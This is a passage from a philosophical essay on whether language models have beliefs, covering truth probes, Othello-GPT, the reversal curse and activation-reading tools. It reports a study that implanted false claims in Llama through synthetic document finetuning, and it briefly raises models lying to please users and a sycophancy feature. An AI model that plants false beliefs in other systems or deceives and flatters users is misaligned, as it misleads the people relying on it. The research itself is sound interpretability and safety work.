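A pattern meets the accuracy requirement if its readings are mostly correct on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. The requirement is close to Davidson's principle of charity and, like charity, applies to some subjects more than others. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that would meet it. Using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, it classified a set of unambiguous truths and lies with 94 per cent accuracy. The probes that became unreliable on negated sentences would not meet the requirement.

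Lewis's version of charity required only that beliefs be reasonable on the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered this standard but rejected it, even though a model trained on falsehoods could make reasonable mistakes. They argued that truth is much easier to check than reasonableness, and that reasonable mistakes don't explain success. But researchers can't check whether "Humans have free will" or "Most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins" is true. And on settled questions, a probe may be tracking something that merely coincides with truth, so accuracy alone can't identify a belief.

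A coherent pattern gives related sentences readings that fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and "The cup is not to the right of the dog" should get the opposite one. The pattern must also cover combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The contrast-consistent probes that had learned to detect the word "not" passed a narrow test of coherence, since their readings for a statement and its negation added up to almost 1. But such a probe isn't coherent, because it gives high readings to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", which can't both be true.

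A wider test would catch this mistake, but even a perfectly coherent pattern could be tracking something other than truth. For example, a pattern could track what is true in a possible world where Paris is in Italy, and it would be coherent because everything true in that world fits together. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "believed by most Westerners" as another property that could pass, but this is less of a problem because majority opinion isn't always coherent. If 60 per cent of people believe one thing and 60 per cent believe another, as few as 20 per cent may believe both. Testing enough sentences that combine disputed claims could therefore expose a pattern that tracked the majority view.

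Uniformity requires that one way of reading the pattern work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on simple sums also worked on statements about cities, which partly meets this requirement. A pattern would fail it if researchers had to reverse the direction whenever the subject changed. Herrmann and Levinstein saw some evidence of failure in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that plain and negated statements about cities could have different truth directions. A researcher who had compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters reported, in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, that truth probes seemed to generalise better in the larger models.

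Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions on belief, because it depends partly on what researchers can read from a model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and call it a pragmatic requirement. If a model tracked the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They would also accept a more complicated method of reading if it worked across subjects. For example, a model might judge "A and B" several layers after it judges A and B separately, and researchers who knew this could read each judgment from the right layer. Uniformity does help with the limits of accuracy, because we can trust a probe on unsettled subjects, such as free will or vitamins, only if we have reason to think that the model handles them in the same way as settled ones.

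The use requirement is that the model tend to use the pattern as a believer would use a belief. Suppose a model chooses an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. A researcher then pushes its activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now picks the newspaper, because a newspaper gives some protection, she has evidence that it uses the pattern. A pattern that a probe can read but that has no effect on the model's answers would fail the requirement, just as a tree's rings reveal its age but the tree doesn't use that information.

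It is easier to check whether a model uses a representation of grammar than whether it uses a belief. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". But the effect of a belief depends on the believer's goals. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, yet they would give opposite answers. Use also isn't enough to make a representation a belief, since a model uses its representation of plurals, which is not a belief. A smoke alarm meets two of the requirements, because its state is accurate and sets off the siren. But the alarm can't combine that state with others, and it deals with only one subject.

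All four requirements apply to a model at a single time. People's beliefs also last, and they change in fairly predictable ways. Under a standard rule, someone who learns E should give A the probability she previously gave A assuming E. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether to require anything similar of a model, whose beliefs might change during training or a conversation.

### How well do models meet them?

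In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four requirements. They trained linear probes on the models' residual streams and on single attention heads. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the residual stream as a model's central pathway, which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

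| Requirement | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether activations distinguish true statements from false ones | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes used across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data | Truth directions consistent across subjects |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

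The results were most encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of what it does.

How much this supports attributing beliefs to a model depends on the details of each test. Probes trained on varied data can show that one direction works across many subjects. But a researcher who wants to know what a model believes about free will has no agreed answers to train on, so she also needs to know how well a probe does on subjects left out of its training. Steering has to change behaviour in the right way, since steering a model to answer in French changes its behaviour without changing any belief about the world. The moderate result for coherence is hard to judge because people are not fully coherent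 either, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for how coherent a model must be.

### Can training implant a belief?

Another approach is to try to give a model a new belief and examine the result. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia supposedly withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, contradicted older news or technical facts. The most outrageous, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

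The researchers compared three methods. The simplest was a prompt presenting the claim as true. A language model wrote 20 versions meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second, mechanistic editing, altered a small part of the model to replace one association with another, such as linking baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote many types of documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama further on 40,000 of these documents, each starting with a tag, and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without the tag and the ordinary texts, the model mentioned the claim too often in answers to unrelated questions.

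Slocum and colleagues measured what they called belief depth, starting with whether a model applied the claim when nobody asked about it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The budget is relevant because an oven's temperature affects how long it lasts. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true claim or the false one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

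Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, though less well on practical tasks involving the most outrageous claims. The effects could reach distant subjects, as when an implanted belief about gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

The models differed more when the researchers challenged them. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and they had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the implanted story. The researchers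 repeated part of the study with Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, and extra reasoning did not reliably lead it to reject the implanted claims.

Internal measurements gave a similar result. In models trained on documents, activations for the implanted claims often resembled those for facts the models had learned in the ordinary way. The two remained distinct in prompted models, and also after document training when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. One model implanted with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it, so its internal state played part of the role of a belief.

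Robustness is an imperfect test of belief. A prompted model that changes its answer when someone asks what it "actually" believes may be like an actor who stops playing a role, which supports the researchers' view that it never believed the claim. But a believer should also give up a belief when the evidence against it is good enough. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner is able to change it in response to strong evidence, so a claim that survived every possible challenge would not be a belief. The implanted claims may still have been open to revision, since a model trained on 40,000 documents might reasonably give them more weight than one opponent's arguments. Researchers could distinguish stubbornness from belief by varying the strength of the opposing evidence and measuring whether the model's confidence falls as that evidence gets stronger.

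### Should behaviour come first?

The prompted models and the models trained on documents did equally well on many tasks, and researchers needed further tests to distinguish them. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research on belief in language models should start with such tests. They criticise a common method in which researchers list the features of belief, look for an internal pattern that has them, and conclude that the pattern is a belief. In their view, the results are too fragile to tell us how to steer a model, when to trust it, or what we might owe it.

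Friedman and Duede worry, among other things, that researchers find the concepts they were already looking for. When researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello, they got very different results depending on whether they described the squares by colour or by whose turn it was. The patterns may also be unlike anything in a human mind. Friedman and Duede cite Bürger and colleagues, who concluded that models track truth along two directions, a general one and one sensitive to negation.

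For example, suppose each sentence has two coordinates, with the general one first. A true plain sentence is at (1, 1) and a false one at (−1, −1), while a true negated sentence is at (1, −1) and a false one at (−1, 1). A probe that reads only the general coordinate is right about every sentence, while one that reads only the other coordinate is right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one. Friedman and Duede think that a truth direction used only in some cases would be a significant difference from our own minds. But Block's Martians could have beliefs even though their minds worked differently from ours, and researchers who know about both directions can read the general one.

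Friedman and Duede's main objection is harder to answer. They think current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. A lawyer, for example, may build a defence on the assumption that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. In court, she reasons from the assumption, acts on it and keeps her other arguments consistent with it, much as she would if she believed it. To discover that she doesn't, we would have to see what she does elsewhere, or when more is at stake. She might refuse to let him look after her savings, for instance. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and remain the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes.

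The model that used the inverse cube law and then identified it as false is a case of this kind. It may have accepted the law to solve the problems without believing it. Or it may have had conflicting beliefs that affected its answers in different contexts, as philosophers who think minds are fragmented would suggest. Readings from one set of labelled sentences would not be enough to decide between these explanations.

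Friedman and Duede therefore propose testing models in many settings. They treat a conversation as a model's environment, and suggest varying the model's training, instructions, prompts, tools and the amount of earlier text available to it. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models answered questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models argued or read about an issue, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) also study models' choices. They have models choose between two options with graded attributes, and compare the attribute a model says mattered most with the one its choices suggest mattered most.

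The case for studying behaviour before mechanisms comes partly from neuroscience. Some weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming each other's signals. Researchers studied this by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that these broad signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. This is a good reason to let behaviour guide the search for mechanisms, but the researchers still had to look for the mechanism.

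Friedman and Duede also suggest that we can answer many practical questions without deciding whether language models have mental states. This seems right when we ask whether a long conversation makes a model less reliable, but wrong when we ask what we owe a model, at least if the desire theory of wellbeing is true. In that case, we need to know whether the model has any desires we could satisfy or frustrate.

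### Representing without acting

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. To have beliefs and desires, a model needs both. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong, but that the evidence about action is inconclusive.

Theories of content such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's suggest five conditions on representation. The internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. There is evidence that Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, meets several of these conditions. Probes could read whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.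 When researchers edited the activations that represented the board, the network's predicted moves changed. It also did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, so it wasn't just repeating games it had memorised.

As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite GPT-3's handling of colour words. The model had learned only from text, but after seeing examples that matched shades of red with numerical colour codes, it could match shades of blue with their codes. This suggests that its representations of colour words had some of the same similarities as the colours. On selection, training adjusts a network's weights to reduce errors, much as evolution favours traits that help an organism survive. Unlike mutations, these adjustments are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this matters for whether a state has a function.

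These networks might keep only what they need to predict the next token. Imagine a machine with two hidden states. Its next light will be red in either state, but the light after that will be green in one state and blue in the other. A network that tracked only the next light would not need to distinguish the two states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested ordinary language models on long sequences produced by processes with hidden states. The researchers trained linear probes at each layer to read how probable each hidden state was, using 1,000 positions in a sequence, and then tested the probes on 4,000 others.

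The probes could read these probabilities, which the researchers call "belief states". The researchers compared the results with controls for other explanations, including that the activations contained only next-token predictions. For one process, called Mess3, a linear probe can't distinguish belief states from next-token predictions even in theory, and as expected, it detected nothing beyond those predictions. The study tests carefully what the activations contain, but "belief state" is a technical term for a set of probabilities, and a network could contain such probabilities without using them as a believer would.

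Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that a system can meet their conditions to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses moves with thousands of small rules instead of a few general principles, which would make its behaviour look less like reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein are still confident that language models meet the conditions much better than a vacuum cleaner does.

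Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's answer. If a model gives one opinion in the morning and another in the afternoon, an interpreter will struggle to find one set of goals behind both. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give different answers to achieve it. Its inconsistency would then be evidence that it was lying rather than that it lacked beliefs.

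Coding agents strengthen the case for stable dispositions. They divide a task into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. We can naturally explain this by saying that an agent believes the code has an error and wants to fix it. But users set these agents' goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the agents usually start each session without memories of earlier ones. An interpretationist needs to find beliefs and desires together in a pattern of behaviour, so evidence about representations alone could not show her whether an agent has beliefs. For a representationalist, evidence about internal states counts directly, though the states must still have the right effects.

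### Can behaviour be the same for different reasons?

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the hours start again after 12. Early in training, it memorised the sums in its training data and answered all of them correctly, but it did badly on new ones. After much more training, it learned a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it did well on new sums too. The network gave the same answers to the training sums at both stages, but it used different methods to reach them.

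Friedman and Duede could reply that testing the network on new sums was enough to reveal the difference, just as challenging the models revealed the difference between prompting and document training. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks behavioural evidence is useless, but the new sums didn't reveal what the general method was. Researchers learned this by examining the network's internal computations, and knowing the method helps them predict its answers to sums nobody has tried. Block's machine is the extreme case, because no conversation within its limits would reveal that it was looking up its replies.

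According to (N), a fully informed interpreter could discover every belief from behaviour. Someone who accepts this may reply that these internal differences are not differences in belief, because an interpreter would have to attribute the same beliefs to any two systems that would do the same things in every possible circumstance. Block argues against the corresponding claim about intelligence, but it is less clear that his argument works for belief. In practice, researchers can run only a limited number of tests, and two systems that behave the same way in all of them may differ on the next one.

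### Does the use requirement concede the point?

The use requirement partly supports Friedman and Duede's position. A researcher can't tell whether a pattern plays the role of a belief by examining the pattern alone. She must also know what someone with that belief would do, for example that a person who thought umbrellas were useless would take a newspaper instead. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that testing for use requires an overall understanding of what a model is doing, which researchers don't yet have. Friedman and Duede's varied tests could help provide it.

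Even if a belief must guide behaviour, behaviour may not be the best place to look for it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers could identify a model's stable beliefs from behaviour alone, and applying the use requirement means identifying which internal state produces the behaviour. Davidson's account of action raises the same issue, since it distinguishes the reason that led the woman at the switch to act from one she merely had. An observer would have to infer from her other behaviour which reason that was. With a model, a researcher can suppress one candidate state, leave the other in place and see whether the action changes.

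Interventions and varied tests could also help distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose a model is told to argue that a man is innocent of fraud and does so well, but in another task it recommends against lending him money. Its behaviour already suggests that it only accepts his innocence for the sake of the argument. If a well-tested probe classifies "He is innocent" as false in both tasks, and changing the representation that the probe detects makes the model recommend the loan, the researcher has evidence that the model represents him as guilty even while defending him.

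## Can internal states be told apart as finely as sentences?

A probe that classifies "He is innocent" as false does not show which description the model uses to represent the man. He may be the defendant, a loan applicant and the tallest person in court at once, and a pattern that tracks his guilt would track it under all three descriptions. Davidson raised the same difficulty about the dog under the oak.

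Training a probe on labeled examples can't remove this difficulty when two statements are true in exactly the same cases. Every example gets the same label under both statements, so training produces the same probe whichever one the researcher has in mind.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, is a good test because its board can be described in two ways. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player flips any line of enemy discs that she traps between two of her own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input listed only the squares played, such as E3, and not the disc colours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

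Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares and did little better than probes on an untrained network. More flexible, non-linear probes were almost perfectly accurate, so the researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Black discs are therefore "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. With these labels, a linear probe was enough:

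| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe can only compute am + bt + d, for some fixed numbers a, b and d, and call the disc black if the result is positive. To get the black discs right, it needs

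a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0.

Adding these gives d > 0. To get the white discs right, it needs

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0,

and adding these gives d < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both, but a non-linear probe can in effect multiply m by t. The colours are there to be worked out, though a linear probe can't read them.

Both teams also changed the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them in small steps until the non-linear probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours". Each team then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. The average was 2.72 mistakes without intervention, 0.12 with the non-linear method and 0.10 with the linear one.

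These results show that the network uses what the probes detect, but they don't favour either description. In any single position, turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, so both descriptions predict the same legal moves. Better evidence for "mine" and "yours" comes from how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that responded only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that responded only to the opponent's.

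A researcher could test the two descriptions by changing the network's representation of whose turn it is without changing the discs. If the network uses colours, it should predict the other player's legal moves. If it uses "mine" and "yours", its predictions should stay the same, because the arrangement of "mine" and "yours" discs alone determines which moves are legal.

### Content or format?

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* concludes from these findings that the network encodes discs relative to the player rather than by colour. Chalmers describes the same network as representing that there is a black disc on a particular square. These descriptions are compatible if the first is about how the network stores the board and the second is about what it can work out.

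"This disc is mine" and "This disc is black" differ in truth value on White's turns, so different labels could lead to different probes. But if we take the discs and the turn together, the two descriptions fit exactly the same positions. Someone who thinks contents are sets of possible worlds will say that the whole state has one content and that the probes have discovered its format. Similarly, a driver's map may keep north at the top or turn with the car. As long as each has a compass needle, both maps put every street in the same place, but the one that turns makes it easier to see that the shop is on the left.

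A follower of Frege can reply that this ease matters to content. A driver who thinks of the shop as on her left can turn at once, while one who thinks of it as west of her must first work out which way she is facing. These may be two ways of thinking of one place, just as Lois has two ways of thinking of one man. The probing results show which description a simple probe can read, but we need a theory of content to say whether a difference in how easily a probe reads them is a difference in what the network represents.

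Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since distances are never negative, each quantity determines the other. For example, two objects are 3 metres apart in exactly those worlds where the square of their distance is 9. A linear probe would fit the square better, but that reflects the unit's scale. They suggest that which feature seems natural may depend on the observer, and warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network.

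In Othello, too, "black" and "belongs to the player who moved first" apply to the same discs in every game, because Black always moves first. A probe would therefore get the same labels for both, whichever games we chose. A person can still tell them apart by imagining a version in which White starts. The network's training data contained an order of moves but no colours, which gives us some reason to prefer "belongs to the player who moved first". Davidson would have approved of using this training history, but it is evidence from outside the activations.

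The finding has held up fairly well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work even on a single-layer network, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) presents further evidence of an internal board in models as recent as Qwen2.5. But the board may not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

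### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to infer "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, give the example of a model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" but can't complete "Bob's wife is". Not every such sentence can be reversed, since "Fido is a dog" does not imply "A dog is Fido". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a failure only when the reversed statement follows from the original.

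Researchers who edit facts in models have run into the same problem. Chalmers describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Such edits can also depend on individual words, so that the model handles "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), all editing methods had this weakness in some form.

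Later results make it less likely that the failure is a basic limit of models that predict text from left to right, as many researchers had thought. Ma and colleagues raised a billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. They also proved that a one-layer network can learn to reverse facts. Other researchers have had some success by reordering parts of sentences, adding reversed examples, or changing the training so that direction matters less.

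The failure resembles opacity because the model responds differently to two descriptions of one marriage. But Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, and if someone told her, she could reason from either name to the other. The model has been given the equivalent fact and can use it in only one direction. Similarly, a man who can recite the alphabet may hesitate when asked which letter comes before Q because he learned to reach P from O, not because he has two ways of thinking of P. Training may have made "Bob" the response to one cue without connecting it to others.

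A network's states can be too sensitive to wording to count as fine-grained beliefs. Someone who believes that Alice's husband is Bob should be able to use that belief when thinking about Bob. If they can't, we may doubt that they understand "husband", or that they hold the belief at all.

### What would a probe have to show?

Language models already know that Superman is Clark Kent, so a test for opacity needs an invented case. Suppose a researcher trains a model on stories about a masked rescuer called the Heron and a shy clerk called Tom Pike. They are the same man, but no story says so. She also has a truth probe that she trained on unrelated subjects. She would have good evidence of opacity if she found all of the following:

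1. The probe reads "The Heron is brave" as true and "Tom Pike is brave" as false. It still does so when she paraphrases or translates the sentences, or replaces the names with "the man in the grey mask" and "the clerk on the second floor".
2. Changing the state behind the first reading changes the model's answers and plans about the Heron, but not those about Tom Pike.
3. After the model learns that the Heron is Tom Pike, the reading for "Tom Pike is brave" rises, though no text has called him brave. Facts about the clerk also carry over to the Heron.
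4. The readings do not merge in this way if the model learns instead that the Heron is Tom Pike's brother.

Almost any change of wording changes the activations, so the paraphrases are needed to rule out that the activations differ only because the words do. The third result would be hardest to explain by wording alone, because in it the model treats what it has learned about two people as information about one.

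Both sentences are true, so the probe could not have produced different readings by tracking the facts. It would be reading how the model takes things to be. But the researcher still used two sentences to separate the two contents. Davidson's interpreter does something similar when she finds out which sentences a speaker holds true, except that the researcher looked for the answer in the activations.

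Kripke's example of Peter, who thinks Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are two different men, would be a harder test, because the distinction can't come from the name. The researcher could have the model learn from musical texts that Paderewski has broken his arm. Suppose it then predicted that the politician would shake hands as usual, even though, for other people with two careers, it applied what it learned in one context to the other. She would then have evidence of a distinction that doesn't depend on a difference in names. Finding different activations for "Paderewski" in a concert review and a report on parliament would not be enough, because the surrounding words also differ.

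### The label problem

People usually decide which distinctions a probe will look for. They choose the sentences and mark them as true or false, so the precision of the result may come from their language rather than the network. For Othello, a program applying the rules could supply the labels, but people had still decided to sort discs by colour. Contrast-consistent search needs no truth labels, but it starts from statements and their negations.

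Sparse autoencoders depend less on our choices because researchers don't specify in advance which distinctions to find. But when people or language models name the features, the names can again add precision that comes from our language. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers usually judge a name by how well it predicts when the feature will be active. A name could do this equally well if it described something that merely occurs alongside what the feature represents. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model trained to explain a feature from its direction alone, without the texts that activate it. This may save work, but the explanation is still in a human language.

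An autoencoder study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature that researchers named after the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the feature, so its name may be too specific. He also doubts that a feature named "sycophancy" shows that the model has a concept of sycophancy. The feature is active when the model flatters people, and someone can flatter people without having the concept.

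Researchers can check a feature's name by testing the feature on cases that the name distinguishes. If a feature is named "Golden Gate Bridge", they can test whether it responds differently to that bridge and a similar one elsewhere. If it doesn't, the name is more specific than the feature. Researchers need words to describe the cases, but those words don't determine the result. The check can't distinguish between two names that apply in all the same cases, as with distance and its square.

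### Tools that answer in sentences

Some newer tools turn activations directly into sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. A researcher types a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with placeholders in front of it. At each placeholder, she adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

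h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The fraction rescales v to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as the activation it is added to. The oracle then writes an answer.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. Some were questions with known answers, such as whether a statement was true. In others, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. This task needs no labels because the answers come from the text itself, but people wrote that text.

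Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could do more than recover the words a model had just read. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only "My name is" and a person's name as input. The oracle had to answer questions about that person, such as what they liked to eat. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent before the oracle training. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent.

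The low scores may be partly due to the trained models, not just the oracles. The models answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. As with the reversal curse, what the models had learned seems to have depended on how the question was phrased.

An oracle always answers in a sentence, however vague the activation may be. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and will answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is. So if an oracle writes "The disc is black", we can't tell whether it found the colour in the activation, worked it out, or chose the word a person would probably use. An oracle may also fail to report a concept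 that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words.

### Can reconstruction replace labels?

In May 2026, Anthropic published a successor to the oracles that checks descriptions without labels. The method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two altered copies of a model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

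The score is the fraction of the variation among activations that the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. But both copies first learned from summaries of texts written by Claude, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

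A high score can hide the loss of a fine distinction. Suppose that each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for texts about people and −1 for texts about places, and the second is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on which of two names the text uses. If all the combinations are equally common, the average squared distance from the mean is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. A description that gives only the first number leaves an error of 0.1² = 0.01, so its score is

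1 − 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99.

It has captured 99 per cent of the variation without capturing anything about the name. If the difference between the Heron and Tom Pike were this small, the training would do little to make the verbalizer mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes in the descriptions were more reliable than the details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly mention the Joseon dynasty but name a source that wasn't in the text. Descriptions can also leave details out. In a hypothetical example from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a sentence gives the date and host of the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, but the verbalizer's description states only that there was an award ceremony.

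*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) traces part of the problem to asking the reconstructor for a single activation. "An award ceremony" fits many more activations than a full account of the evening does, but the two sets may have the same average, in which case the reconstructor's best prediction is the same for both. The paper proposes rewarding a description according to the whole range of activations that fit it. In tests on three families of models, this kept descriptions as useful as before and slowed the growth of unsupported detail. This is a promising way to keep a description only as precise as the activation allows.

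Some evidence suggests that the descriptions work through their meaning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly. A researcher could therefore test for opacity by replacing "the Heron" with "Tom Pike" in a description and checking whether the score falls further than it does after a paraphrase. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that these tools can also describe the difference between two activations, so the researcher could use them to look for what separates the two names. But when the team subtracted one word's activation from a combination of others, the description rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

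Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, and the text may still describe that activation wrongly. Their example is a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Earlier researchers had found a Texas feature that was active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When those researchers replaced it with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". The descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first gives a clue to how the model reached its answer. If the reconstructor recovered only Texas from each, both descriptions would get the same score.

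A real activation contains more than Texas, as Šekrst and Geld admit, so the scores would probably differ. But the phrase that brought the reconstructor closer would score higher, possibly for the wrong reason, so their objection seems right about what the score can establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on the score alone. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description of a model that was writing a rhyme, then used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model. It abandoned "rabbit" about half the time. This supports the claim that the state was connected with the coming rhyme, but a much finer claim would need an equally specific test.

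### Captions from brain scans

Neuroscientists face the label problem too. For *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched short videos that other people had captioned. A language model turned each caption into a list of numbers, and a linear decoder learned to predict these numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, a program started with a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly replaced or added words, keeping the versions whose numbers best matched the decoder's prediction. After 100 rounds, it had a readable description.

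Researchers could use the descriptions to pick out the right video from 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. The method also worked when people recalled a video instead of watching it. To test whether the descriptions were more than lists of things in the scene, Horikawa shuffled their words. The shuffled versions matched both the videos and the predicted numbers less well, even when only the nouns were swapped. So the scans seem to carry information about who did what to whom, such as whether a bird ate a snake or the reverse.

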